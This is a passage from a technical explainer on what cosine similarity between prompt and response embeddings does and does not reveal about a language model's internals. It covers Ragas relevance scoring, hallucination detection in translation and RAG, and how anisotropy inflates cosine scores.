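# What embedding similarity between inputs and outputs shows about a language model's internal representations

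## What is compared: embeddings, cosine similarity, inputs and outputs

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that stands for a word, a text or some other item. The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, which measures how nearly they point in the same direction. *Semantics at an Angle* (You, 2025) traces the measure to document search in the 1970s, when the Smart system represented documents and queries as vectors of word counts and ranked the documents by their angle to the query. Researchers later applied it to vectors learned by neural networks, and now use it on large language models, which write text by predicting one small piece at a time.

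People commonly convert a prompt and a language model's response into vectors, compute the cosine similarity between them, and conclude from a value such as 0.85 that the model understood the prompt. Protect AI's *Relevance Scanner*, a filter for chatbot output, automates the measurement. It embeds the prompt and the output, computes the cosine and compares it with a threshold, which is 0.5 in the sample code. A remark about the Eiffel Tower in response to a question about mitochondria fails the check. In research, *Semantic Variability of Replies Across LLMs* (2026) also embeds messages and replies, and treats a higher cosine as greater "semantic alignment".

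Cosine similarity may work well enough for catching an answer about the Eiffel Tower. Using it to support the conclusion about understanding is much harder to justify, because that conclusion concerns what happened inside the model.

### From a prompt to the next token

A language model first cuts a prompt into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or special symbols (Karbasi, 2026, *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence*). The prompt "Earth's natural satellite is the" might become the six tokens "Earth", "'s", "natural", "satellite", "is" and "the". For each token, the model looks up a stored vector, often thousands of numbers long. This input-token vector is the same wherever the token occurs.

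The model then runs the six vectors through a stack of layers. At every position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the input-token vector. Each layer computes something from the running vectors and adds the result. If x is the input-token vector at some position and f₁, f₂ and so on are the vectors that successive layers add there, the running vector after layer n is

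h = x + f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ

An activation is the vector at one layer and one position. The attention mechanism in each layer brings in information from earlier positions, so the activation at "satellite" differs between "Earth's natural satellite" and "a television satellite", although both start from the same stored vector. Karbasi gives the example of "bank", which needs different representations in "river bank" and "bank account".

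After the last layer, only the activation at the final position, above "the", is used to predict the next token. This activation is called the context vector. The model also has an unembedding vector for every token in its vocabulary. It scores each token by taking the dot product of the context vector and that token's unembedding vector, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. A well-trained model gives "moon" a high probability. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process to get the next one.

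The model therefore produces a 200-token response from 200 context vectors and never forms a single vector for the whole response. Comparing "the input" with "the output" requires choosing among input-token vectors, activations at some layer, context vectors and unembedding vectors, or getting a vector from outside the model.

### The cosine of two vectors

For two vectors u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

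The dot product u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries. The length ‖u‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/(5×5) = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. If v is (4, −3) instead, the cosine is 0, a right angle. If v is (−3, −4), it points in the opposite direction from u, and the cosine is −1, the lowest possible value. The 0.85 in the opening example corresponds to an angle of about 32 degrees.

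Doubling v to (8, 6) doubles its dot product with u to 48, but the cosine stays at 0.96 because cosine similarity ignores length. People often want this, since a vector's length can vary with word frequency or the length of the text. But You points to research in which vector length carries information of its own, such as how informative a word is. A language model's last step uses the dot product, so the length of an unembedding vector can change which token scores highest.

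### The model's own vectors and a second model's vectors

The vector from outside the language model usually comes from a text-embedding model, a separate network trained to turn a whole text into one vector. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* describes two current models, which return vectors of 1,536 and 3,072 numbers by default, scaled to length 1. Protect AI's scanner uses a text-embedding model, and anyone who reports a single cosine for a prompt and a response very likely does too.

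The score is cos(E(p), E(r)), where E is the text-embedding model, p is the prompt and r is the response. The calculation uses none of the activations of the language model that wrote r, so the score would be identical if a person had typed the same response or another language model had produced it by quite different internal steps. A program that returned every prompt unchanged would score 1. The score can still count as evidence about the language model, as any observation of its behaviour can.

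OpenAI notes that its two text-embedding models contain no information about events after September 2021. If a prompt and a response concern something more recent, the embedding model may lack information that the language model under study has.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared a model's own internal vectors in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They gave LLaMA3-70B, an open language model, descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and had it predict the word. It produced the exact word 79.5 percent of the time with one worked example in the prompt, and 89.5 percent with 24. They then measured how similar the vectors formed from these descriptions were for pairs of concepts, and compared the results with human similarity ratings of word pairs from *SimLex-999* (2014). The rank correlation with the human ratings reached 0.776,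 compared with 0.464 for FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector.

Unlike a scanner's score, this is evidence about LLaMA3-70B's internals. Xu and colleagues compared pairs of concepts inside the model, and the correlation of 0.776 measures how well two rankings agree across many pairs. It is weak evidence about any single pair, and it doesn't show whether a particular response fitted its prompt.

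### Similar, related, correct, understood

Words that often appear together, such as "car" and "road", are not necessarily similar in meaning, as "car" and "automobile" are. *SimLex-999* was created because earlier test sets did not clearly separate the two relationships. In WordSim-353, then the most popular of these sets, "coffee" and "cup" have a higher similarity rating than "car" and "train", even though cars and trains both have wheels and windows and serve a similar purpose. For *SimLex-999*, 500 paid native English speakers rated similarity rather than association, so that "cup" and "mug" count as similar but "coffee" and "cup" do not. *SuperSim* (2021), a Swedish test set, has separate ratings for similarity and relatedness for every pair, and gives "car" and "tyre" as an example of words that are related but not similar.

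The distinction between being related and meaning the same thing matters more for prompts and responses than for single words. An answer is meant to be related to its question but rarely means the same thing, just as "Paris" is not a paraphrase of "What is the capital of France?" A high cosine similarity between them can at best indicate relatedness, which is also what OpenAI says its embeddings measure.

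An answer can be related to a question and still be wrong. "Mitochondria release energy from food" and "Mitochondria store the cell's food" are both on topic, but the second is false. *STILTS-NLI* (2026) describes a system that turns plain requests into commands for an astronomy program. The paper reports the cosine similarity between generated and expected commands on 622 test items, and notes that this score does not assess whether the commands are correct. *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (2026) compares the embeddings of students' answers with human graders' marks. Answers with closer embeddings had somewhat more similar marks on average, but the relationship was not reliable enough to infer that two neighbouring answers deserve the same mark.

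Understanding is even harder to define. A workable minimum is that the model has internal information about what the prompt means and uses it to produce the response, so that the response changes when the meaning changes. High similarity between turns is a poor sign of this, even among people. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (2026) measured the cosine between consecutive turns in conversations and found much higher values in machine-generated dialogues than in natural ones, at every child age. People in natural conversation understand each other even though their replies are less similar to the previous turn. Creativity research even favors low similarity. Open Scoring's *Semantic Scoring* uses the distance between a prompt and a response to measure originality, so less similar responses score higher.

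### From a high cosine to shared understanding

In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the term "measurement by renaming" for the habit of computing a geometric quantity and then naming it after the thing one hoped to measure. They examined 17 influential papers that propose text-based measures of social concepts such as bias. None fully showed that its measure was distinct from nuisance factors such as topic or style. Inferring "the model and the user share an understanding" from "the cosine is 0.85" requires at least four assumptions.

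1. The embedding captures meaning. *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025) notes that this requires an embedding model trained with cosine similarity in view. Even then other properties of the text get in, among them its length, as *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) stresses. Li and colleagues treat an embedding as a part for the quantity of interest joined to a part for everything else. Suppose that two texts share a topic part of length 3 and that the parts for their claims, each of length 1, point in opposite directions. The dot product is 9 − 1 = 8, the product of the lengths is 10, and the cosine is 0.8 for two texts that contradict each other.

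2. The angle is the right thing to measure. Li and colleagues point out that no theory guarantees this, even for an embedding that contains only the quantity of interest. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) adds a mathematical reason for caution: stretching or skewing a space of vectors in a reversible way keeps all the information in it and still changes the cosines.

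3. The value stands out from chance. In GiliGold's post *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, a user of one embedding model reports 0.847 for "beautiful" and "wound", and 0.824 for "here" and the meaningless string "ajkshdk". One cause of such scores is anisotropy, the crowding of a model's vectors into a few directions. The scale differs from one embedding model to the next, so 0.85 has no fixed meaning.

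4. The model uses what the cosine measures. A text-embedding model's score gives no direct evidence of this, since it never touches the language model's internals. With the model's own vectors the assumption still needs support, because an activation can contain information that later layers ignore.

The score that unrelated texts get by chance is the assumption people most often fail to check, though it is the easiest to check. Protect AI's scanner uses version 1.5 of an embedding model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) by default. According to BAAI's documentation, *bge base en v1.5*, the preceding version's scores ran from roughly 0.6 to 1, so a score above 0.5 did not show that two sentences were similar. Version 1.5 reduces the problem. BAAI recommends relying on the order of scores and, where a threshold is unavoidable, setting it at 0.8, 0.85 or even 0.9 based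 on the distribution in one's own data. Fixed bands are still in use. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), which compares answers from people and from language models, treats scores of 0.8 and above as showing closely equivalent content. That may suit the embeddings used there, but the cut-off does not carry over to a model on which unrelated words reach 0.847.

To test an interpretation of similarity scores, researchers can collect human ratings of the same pairs and check whether the cosines rank them in the same order. *Aligned Machine* (2026) does this with comparative judgements from a crowd instead of a small panel of experts. Researchers can also compute a mismatched-pair baseline, the average similarity of inputs paired with the wrong outputs, which serves as the chance level. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) uses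 a stricter baseline. It compares how similar two models' stories are when the prompt is the same and when the prompts differ but cover closely related subjects. If the same-prompt stories are no more alike than the others, the general subject explains the similarity.

Researchers can also make edits with a known effect, such as inserting "not" into a response, and check that the score changes to match the new meaning. Li and colleagues suggest having a language model rewrite a text to remove the property of interest while keeping the topic, then subtracting the rewritten text's score from the original's. Xu and colleagues instead edited the prompt, pairing a description with a meaningless label and then asking for the word that fitted the description. LLaMA3-70B copied the label when it had no other example, but switched to the proper word as correct examples of other concepts were added,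 and copying alone can't easily explain that switch.

Two further methods need access to the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to test whether it can predict a given piece of information from them. In an intervention, researchers change an activation while the model is running and measure how the output changes. In the example above, they could replace the activation at "satellite" with one from "Earth's nearest star is the" and check whether "moon" becomes less likely and "sun" more likely. If so, the model was using something in the original activation.

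## A prompt or source text compared with the output by a separate embedding model

Unlike a probe or an intervention, a text-embedding model requires only two texts, so anyone can use one to score the output of any system. How to interpret the score depends on the task. A low cosine between a translation and its source is a warning sign because the two should have the same meaning, whereas a good answer differs in meaning from its question. An answer drawn from a document should follow from the document but may leave out most of its content.

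### Questions and answers

For the question "When was the first Super Bowl?", the useless reply "You are asking when the first Super Bowl took place" would very probably have a higher cosine similarity to the question than the correct answer, "1967".

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, avoid this problem by never comparing the question with the answer. Ragas is a set of automatic measures for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program looks up documents relevant to a question and passes them to a language model along with the question. Its "answer relevance" score works backwards from the answer:

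1. A language model receives the answer, without the question, and writes a question that the answer would fit. It does this n times.
2. An embedding model turns the original question q and the generated questions q₁ to qₙ into vectors.
3. The program computes the cosine between the original question and each generated one, and takes the average.

answer relevance = (1/n) × [cos(E(q), E(q₁)) + … + cos(E(q), E(qₙ))]

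If an answer is to the point, the questions generated from it should mean the same as the original, so a high cosine is the right thing to look for. Ragas' current documentation, *Response Relevancy*, gives the example of a question asking where France is and what its capital is. From the reply "France is in western Europe", a language model generates questions about location but none about the capital, which lowers the score. A reply that also names Paris scores higher. The documentation reports a score of 0.917 for a full-sentence reply giving the date of the first Super Bowl.

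Es and colleagues state that the score does not measure factual accuracy. If the reply dated the first Super Bowl to 1977, a language model would generate much the same questions and the score would hardly change. A correct answer can also score badly, since nobody could reconstruct the question from "1967" alone. AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy*, which copies the Ragas procedure, sets the score to 0 when every generation flags the answer as noncommittal, so an honest "I don't know" would rank below a confident wrong date.

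Es and colleagues tested the score on 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022. For each page, ChatGPT wrote a question, a normal answer and a deliberately incomplete one. Two people judged which answer was more relevant, and they agreed in about 90 percent of cases. In 78 percent of pairs, the score was higher for the answer the judges preferred, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. ChatGPT agreed with the judges 52 percent of the time when asked to rate each answer from 0 to 10, and 40 percent of the time when asked to pick the better answer. With only 50 pairs, the margin of error on the 78 percent is about eleven points either way. The answers in each pair were meant to differ in completeness, so the result may not hold for answers that are complete but padded, or fluent but off topic.

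The language model and embedding model in that test are long out of date, but the procedure is still in use. Ragas now generates three questions by default. *ragR* (2026) implements the score in R as one of four core metrics, and *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) covers it in a study of RAG systems that handle text, images, audio and video. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* also lists it, and readers there could easily forget that a false answer can score above 0.9.

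One way to assess correctness is to compare a response with a reference answer known to be right. This works only if answers with similar embeddings tend to be equally correct. In *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions*, Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer tested this assumption on 992 solutions to four problems from a thermodynamics exam at ETH Zurich. GPT-5.4 converted the handwriting into five kinds of text, from a literal transcription to a structured description of the formulas, diagrams and apparent method. The researchers embedded each version in nine ways and examined all 122,525 pairs of solutions to the same problem.

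The rank correlation between a pair's cosine similarity and the closeness of its marks was at most 0.198, and at most 0.142 for the literal transcriptions. Even the most similar pairs differed in their marks by almost as much as random pairs. The best result came from averaging the last-layer activations of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialized in mathematics, rather than from a dedicated embedding model. But the ten best combinations all scored between 0.177 and 0.198, so the choice among them made little difference. These figures come from one exam at one university, and total marks don't show which step of a solution went wrong.

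A small artificial test suggests why the correlation was so low. A Carnot engine is an idealized heat engine. It takes in heat Q_H at temperature T_H, has a cold side at temperature T_C, and produces the work

W = Q_H × (1 − T_C / T_H)

with both temperatures on the absolute scale. Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer expressed this relationship in five correct statements with different wordings. They then made three false versions of each by changing as little as possible. One version measured the temperatures in degrees Celsius, one turned the fraction upside down, and one confused the work with the heat that the engine discards. The resulting errors are large. For 100 joules of heat, a hot side at 400 kelvin and a cold side at 300, the correct work is 25 joules. The false versions give 79, −33 and 75.

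With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the 20 statements formed five groups by wording, each containing a correct statement and its three false versions. The groups were clearest after the researchers subtracted the average of the 20 vectors from each one, which removes what all the statements have in common. Embeddings that reflected the physics would have put the five correct statements together, or at least grouped the statements that share an error.

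The researchers present this result as plots and give no error rate. The design also favors similarity in wording, because the false versions keep nearly all of the original words. But a grader faces the same situation when a solution that looks right contains one wrong sign. If the groups are representative, a false statement that copies the wording of a reference answer will score higher than a correct statement in different words.

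### Translations

A translation should repeat the meaning of its source, so comparing the two makes more sense than comparing a question with its answer. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) used this comparison to find hallucinations, which in this field are translations partly or wholly unrelated to the source. The paper gives the example of a source about the view from a window translated as a sentence about friendly staff. The small German–English model in the experiments is now of historical interest, but the study is still useful because it applied an internal and an external measure to the same outputs.

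The internal measure is the share of source contribution. This kind of translator predicts each English token from the German sentence and the English it has already produced. If a translation has little to do with its source, the predictions should depend mostly on the English. Dale and colleagues measured this dependence with ALTI+, a method by Ferrando and colleagues (2022). ALTI+ rewrites each layer's computation as a sum with one part for every input token, and estimates how much each part contributes to the total. Repeating this through the layers gives every German token and every earlier English token a percentage share in the next prediction. The researchers added up the German shares for each English token, then averaged these sums over the whole translation. A three-token translation with source shares of 70, 60 and 50 percent would average 60 percent.

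The external measure is the cosine between the embeddings of the source and the translation from a cross-lingual model, which places sentences from different languages in one vector space. Dale and colleagues tried two such models, LaBSE and LASER2. They also tried an entailment model, which estimates the probability that one text follows from another, and multiplied its probabilities for the two directions, source to translation and translation to source.

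Their test set came from Guerreiro and colleagues (2022), who had picked out 3,415 suspicious translations from 1.8 million. Professional annotators judged 323 of them to be hallucinations and another 1,044 to contain less severe errors. In the table, AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspicious than a randomly chosen translation that isn't one, so chance is 50 percent. Precision is the share of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the threshold is set to catch 90 percent of all hallucinations. The first row shows the previous best detector, the average log-probability that the translation model assigned to its own tokens.

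| Measure | AUC, all hallucinations | Precision, all hallucinations | AUC, fully detached | Precision, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 83.0% | 13.9% | 93.5% | 31.0% |
| Source contribution | 84.9% | 12.5% | 98.7% | 67.4% |
| LaBSE cosine | 91.7% | 25.9% | 98.5% | 70.3% |
| LASER2 cosine | 79.4% | 14.4% | 91.2% | 20.8% |
| Entailment, both directions | 90.9% | 24.1% | 98.7% | 60.4% |

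Source contribution and the LaBSE cosine were about equally good at detecting translations with no support in the source, but LaBSE was clearly better across all hallucinations. To catch 291 of the 323 hallucinations, a user would have to flag about 1,120 translations with LaBSE and about 2,330 with source contribution. Dale and colleagues suggest that source contribution did worse because it is averaged over tokens, and a partly hallucinated translation also contains many tokens with a normal source share. All the precision figures depend on the test set, which consists of translations that already looked suspicious. Hallucinations are much rarer in ordinary output, so a larger share of the flagged translations would be false alarms.

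LASER2 computes the same kind of cosine as LaBSE, but it did worse than the log-probability on fully detached hallucinations. The requirement that a translation preserve meaning therefore can't be the whole reason for LaBSE's success. Dale and colleagues point to the difference in training. LaBSE's developers trained it to rank the right translation of a sentence above others, which is close to the job of a hallucination detector, while LASER2's training included no such ranking.

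Hallucinations are also severe errors. Both embedding models missed most of the less severe errors, in which the translation is still based on its source but gets something wrong. So even in translation, a high cosine similarity indicates that two texts are about the same thing, not that their details match. The entailment model's weakness was that it flagged many translations that had only left something out, because it checked entailment in both directions.

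Dale and colleagues also used the scores to repair translations. For each source sentence, they generated several alternatives and picked one using LaBSE, source contribution or an existing quality estimator. Human annotators checked the results for 200 sentences. Each method reduced the number of hallucinations by a factor of 2.5 to 3, and LaBSE did slightly better than the other two.

### Answers checked against documents

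A system that answers from documents may add claims the documents don't support. *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG* (2025) starts from the expectation that unsupported answers will have embeddings further from the documents than supported ones. Alansari and Luqman's survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), describes embedding-based detectors as robust in capturing "semantic discrepancies", but less reliable outside their domain and in languages with few resources.

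Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, found that the expectation fails when the errors are plausible. The score in the main experiments, which should be higher for hallucinations, is the average of three numbers: 1 minus the highest cosine similarity between the response and any of the documents, computed with BAAI's bge base en v1.5; a number from an entailment model; and the share of words in the response that have no similar word in the documents.

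Sinha set the threshold by conformal prediction, a method that derives it from examples. Given 600 responses known to be hallucinations, for instance, one sorts their scores and puts the threshold at about the 30th lowest, so that roughly 95 percent of the scores lie above it. The detector then flags every new response that reaches the threshold. It is guaranteed to catch about 95 percent of new hallucinations, as long as they are of the same kind as the 600.

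This guarantee holds for any score, even a random number, because a detector can always catch more hallucinations by flagging more responses. A better score lowers the false-positive rate, the share of faithful responses flagged by mistake, at the same detection rate. A random score set to catch 95 percent of hallucinations would also flag 95 percent of faithful responses.

| Test set | Source of the errors | Hallucinations caught | Faithful responses flagged |
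|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Six language models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |

The detector easily identified the artificial errors, which Sinha made by pairing a document with the answer to a different question from the same subject area. Those responses averaged 0.49 on the combined score, against 0.11 for faithful ones, and the two ranges did not overlap. On HaluEval, which pairs correct answers with wrong ones from ChatGPT, the averages were 0.33 and 0.30. The detector was useless on HaluEval and only slightly better than random scoring on RAGTruth. Even with the target lowered to catching 80 percent of hallucinations, it flagged 90 percent of the faithful HaluEval answers, compared with the 80 percent expected by chance.

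Sinha's summary attributes the rates of 100, 88 and 50 percent to embedding-based methods, but the combined score produced them. Cosine similarity alone also reached 100 percent on HaluEval, with both BAAI's embedding model and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. The other two rates are less certain. The RAGTruth rate comes from 65 faithful responses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 77 to 95 percent. In WikiBio, 92 percent of the 238 biographies contain hallucinations, so the 50 percent rate comes from at most about 19 faithful texts.

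Entailment models gave mixed results on HaluEval. One model alone flagged every faithful answer, while a combination of two flagged 57 percent of them and caught 93 percent of the hallucinations. Sinha also asked GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, whether each response was faithful to its document. It wrongly rejected only 7 percent of the faithful answers, compared with 100 percent for the cosine, but this exaggerates the difference because GPT-4o-mini caught only 67 percent of the hallucinations. Sinha estimates that the combined score would flag about 78 percent of the faithful answers at the same catch rate, which is still far more than 7 percent. The texts evidently contained enough information to expose many of the errors, but the cosine did not capture it.

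Ragas doesn't use embeddings for this purpose either. Its faithfulness score has a language model split the answer into statements and check each one against the documents. If the documents support four statements out of five, the score is 0.8. In tests by Es and colleagues, this score matched human judgments on 95 percent of answer pairs, compared with 78 percent for answer relevance. The faithfulness pairs were probably easier to judge, since one of the two answers came from ChatGPT without access to the document.

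According to Sinha, newer language models make errors that preserve the topic, style and structure of a faithful answer. Among 30 HaluEval examples that Sinha read, 87 percent of the hallucinations were subtle rewordings or plausible inferences. In WikiBio, 73 percent of the hallucinations involved invented facts, such as awards. Sinha expects embedding-based detection to become less effective as language models improve. That may be right, but the WikiBio texts are biographies by GPT-3 and the HaluEval texts are answers by ChatGPT, so the difference in errors could come from the task, the model or both.

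Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, give an example of how little a decisive word can affect an embedding. They took a 44-word sentence from US federal regulations stating that additional funding "may be available" for certain grants. Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original, compared with 0.98 for "may not be available". The negated sentence may have scored higher because it adds one word instead of two.

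This is a single example, chosen to make a point, and the two sentences don't strictly contradict each other despite the negation, because funding that may be available also may not be. Still, a grant applicant would read them very differently, and the scores don't reflect that difference.

The same study comes closest to an independent check on Sinha, although Kersting and colleagues were promoting their own detection method and used the cosine as a baseline. They had a language model rewrite sentences from the regulations, either changing the wording slightly or clearly changing the meaning. The cosine detector compared each rewrite with the nearest passage in the regulations and could leave about half of the cases undecided. Among the cases it decided, it wrongly flagged 6 of 10,606 faithful rewrites and missed 1,185 of the 4,751 that changed the meaning, or about a quarter.

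That is far better than the result on HaluEval, but the faithful rewrites were easy to recognize because they were designed to be near-copies. Kersting and colleagues attribute the misses to cosine similarity's weakness with negation inside longer passages, which fits Sinha's explanation.

They also tested the detector on answers that a weaker language model gave without seeing the regulations. The cosine reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of about 86 percent. Flagging every answer would have reached about 93 percent, because the regulations contradicted or did not support 714 of the 829 scored answers. The detector also needed a new threshold for each collection of texts. On the study's distance scale (1 minus the cosine), the best threshold was 0.20 for answers about the regulations and 0.42 for sentences from literary works.

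### Evidence about the model's internals

LaBSE detected hallucinations better overall than source contribution, but it provides less evidence about the translator because only source contribution is computed from the translator's own activations. The Ragas score is even less direct evidence about the model that wrote the answer, because it also depends on the language model that generates the questions. Changing the question generator can change the score even when the answer stays the same.

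A similarity score between texts can still suggest what to test. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied language models that write out reasoning steps before their conclusion, and found, using a separate embedding model, that the first step resembles the conclusion more closely than later steps do. On its own, this result could simply mean that the first step and the conclusion both restate the problem.

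Liao and colleagues therefore tested the first step's influence directly. They took the text of a correct conclusion, removed the explicit statement of the answer and gave the rest to the model as its first reasoning step. In a second version, they also changed the correct number by 1 or 10 wherever it still occurred. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered correctly 94.8 percent of the time after the first version and 28.5 percent after the second. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4 and 37 percent. The experiment shows that an error in the first step affects the answer, which the cosine similarities could not show. The researchers didn't examine the activations through which the effect occurs.

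Source contribution does use the model's activations, but a high share is hard to interpret. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) damaged English sentences with misspellings, stray capitals or an inserted token, and collected 2,200 cases in which a Chinese translation turned into a hallucination. The source's share was slightly higher in the hallucinations than in the good translations, by about 0.1, whereas Dale and colleagues had relied on it being lower in hallucinations.

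Both findings may be correct, since the studies calculated the shares by different methods and Dale and colleagues examined hallucinations from undamaged sentences. In the damaged sentences, the pattern of contributions was more informative than their total. During a hallucination, the contributions came mainly from a few source tokens and hardly changed from one output token to the next. So a translation model can depend heavily on the source text without translating its meaning.

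Sinha also tried a measure that compared attention from the response to the document with attention within the response. It flagged every faithful answer in HaluEval. This result is weak evidence against internal measures, because ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers and its activations are not public, so the attention values must have come from another model processing the same text.

*LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) estimates how much four open language models use retrieved documents and how much they use their own stored knowledge. It estimates the first from a distance between distributions and the second from how the predicted tokens change across the layers. On HalluRAG, a test set for hallucinations in RAG systems, the method's AUC was up to 13 percent higher than that of earlier methods based on the same two kinds of use.

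## How far a cosine between sentence embeddings can be trusted

False answers about a document often get high cosines because they share the topic and style of true ones. This error comes from which information the embedding model keeps from a text. Because of how the vectors are arranged, unrelated texts can also have a high cosine, and vectors with much the same information about a sentence can have a cosine near zero.

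### A shared component raises every cosine

Suppose three texts have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The first has a cosine of 0 with the second and −1 with the third. Now give every vector an extra entry of 2, whatever the text is about:

A = (1, 0, 2), B = (0, 1, 2), C = (−1, 0, 2)

Each vector has length √5. The dot product of A and B is 4, so their cosine is 4/5 = 0.8. For A and C it is 3/5 = 0.6. The range from −1 to 1 has shrunk to the range from 0.6 to 1, which is roughly what BAAI reported for its older embedding model. If the shared part has length c, the rest of each vector has length 1, and s is the cosine without the shared part, then

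measured cosine = (c² + s) / (c² + 1)

With c = 10, unrelated texts reach 0.99.

Chance alone would not produce such values, because two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, a common size for small models, almost always have a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1. *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors* (Luisto, 2025) compared the input-token vectors within each of 13 models. The average cosine was positive in every model, ranging from 0.02 in RoBERTa-base to 0.53 in DistilBERT. It was 0.27 in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

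The crowding usually gets worse in later layers. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, compared the activations of random words from different sentences. In GPT-2 their average cosine was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. If random words average 0.99, two uses of the same word with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than random words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted each layer's random-word average from the similarities measured in that layer. After this correction, words from the same sentence in GPT-2 were no more similar than words picked at random.

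Researchers still use this baseline. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) computes it from 10,000 random pairs of code samples at every layer. The paper also divides the length of the average vector by the average length of the vectors, which gives a value near 1 when one shared direction dominates. The problem also occurs in language models that aren't transformers, such as Mamba-130M. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.9999 for that model's internal states, which corresponds to an angle of less than one degree.

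### When crowding changes the order

Subtracting a baseline is enough if the shared component is the same for every text, because the cosines are still in the right order. If the component varies for reasons unrelated to meaning, the order can be wrong, and subtracting a baseline doesn't fix it. Suppose the component is the third entry of each embedding, and it is 2 in some texts and 9 in others. Two texts with the same content, (1, 0, 2) and (1, 0, 9), have a cosine of 0.94, while two unrelated texts, (1, 0, 9) and (0, 1, 9), have a cosine of 0.99.

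Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured how much this matters for 19 encoders (models that turn a text into a vector) with 22 million to 7 billion parameters. Ten are text-embedding models. The other nine are plain language models such as GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B, for which Parupudi used either the average of the token activations or the last one.

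Parupudi used 19 similarity formulas with no adjustable settings to compare the vectors. These included cosine, the dot product, several sums of absolute differences between entries, and a formula that replaces each entry with its rank by size. The test data were seven sets of sentence pairs with human labels for similarity, paraphrase or entailment. For each combination, Parupudi computed the rank correlation between the scores and the labels.

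The best predictor of the results was the share of the variance in the dimension that varies most. In GPT-2, one dimension has 41 percent of the variance, whereas an even spread over 768 dimensions would give each 0.13 percent. Parupudi calls an encoder crowded if this share exceeds 1 percent and well spread if it is lower.

| | Nine crowded encoders | Ten well-spread encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in the top dimension | 1.5% to 41% | 0.2% to 0.5% |
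| Rank correlation of cosine with human labels | 0.324 | 0.602 |
| Average gain from the best other formula | 0.055 | 0.001 |
| Cosine after removing ten dominant directions | 0.417 | about 0.59 |

On well-spread encoders, no other formula was usefully better than cosine. On crowded ones, the rank-based formula by itself gained 0.053, so the 0.055 gain didn't come from picking the best formula afterwards. It works better there because a huge entry counts only as the highest rank, whereas in a dot product it can outweigh all the others.

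Across the 19 encoders, the variance share and the gain had a rank correlation of 0.86. The linear correlation was 0.95, or 0.91 without GPT-2, an extreme case. Model size doesn't explain the pattern. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-7B gained 0.067 and SFR-Embedding-Mistral only 0.004. Vector length doesn't explain it either, since the gains hardly changed after Parupudi scaled every vector to length 1.

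The average cosine of random pairs was a poorer guide. It is 0.70 for E5-large, a text-embedding model with only 0.2 percent of its variance in the top dimension, and 0.57 for Qwen2.5-7B, which has 15 percent of its variance in the top dimension. As in the example where every text has the same extra entry, E5-large's cosines are all high, but their order is still useful.

To test whether the dominant directions cause the trouble, Parupudi removed them. For a direction d of length 1, this means replacing each vector x with

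x − (x · d) d

Parupudi removed the directions along which an encoder's vectors vary most. On the crowded encoders, removing one direction reduced the other formulas' advantage by 38 percent, removing five by 76 percent, and removing ten by 87 percent. Removing ten random directions reduced it by only 10 percent. On well-spread encoders, removing the top ten made cosine slightly worse, so the leading directions in those encoders contain information about meaning.

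The random control rules out that removing ten arbitrary directions would have helped. It can't rule out that something else in the dominant directions caused the damage, and Parupudi doesn't claim that the test proves causation. Parupudi also argues that what matters is how spread out the vectors are, rather than whether the encoder was trained for cosine similarity. That claim depends heavily on two encoders, because the two properties coincide in the others. The vectors of E5-Mistral-7B are crowded together despite such training, and those of multilingual BERT are well spread without it.

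Removing the dominant directions closed only about a third of the gap between 0.324 and 0.602, so crowding explains part of why plain language models are weak encoders. The rest may come from differences in what the vectors contain.

### Correcting the vectors

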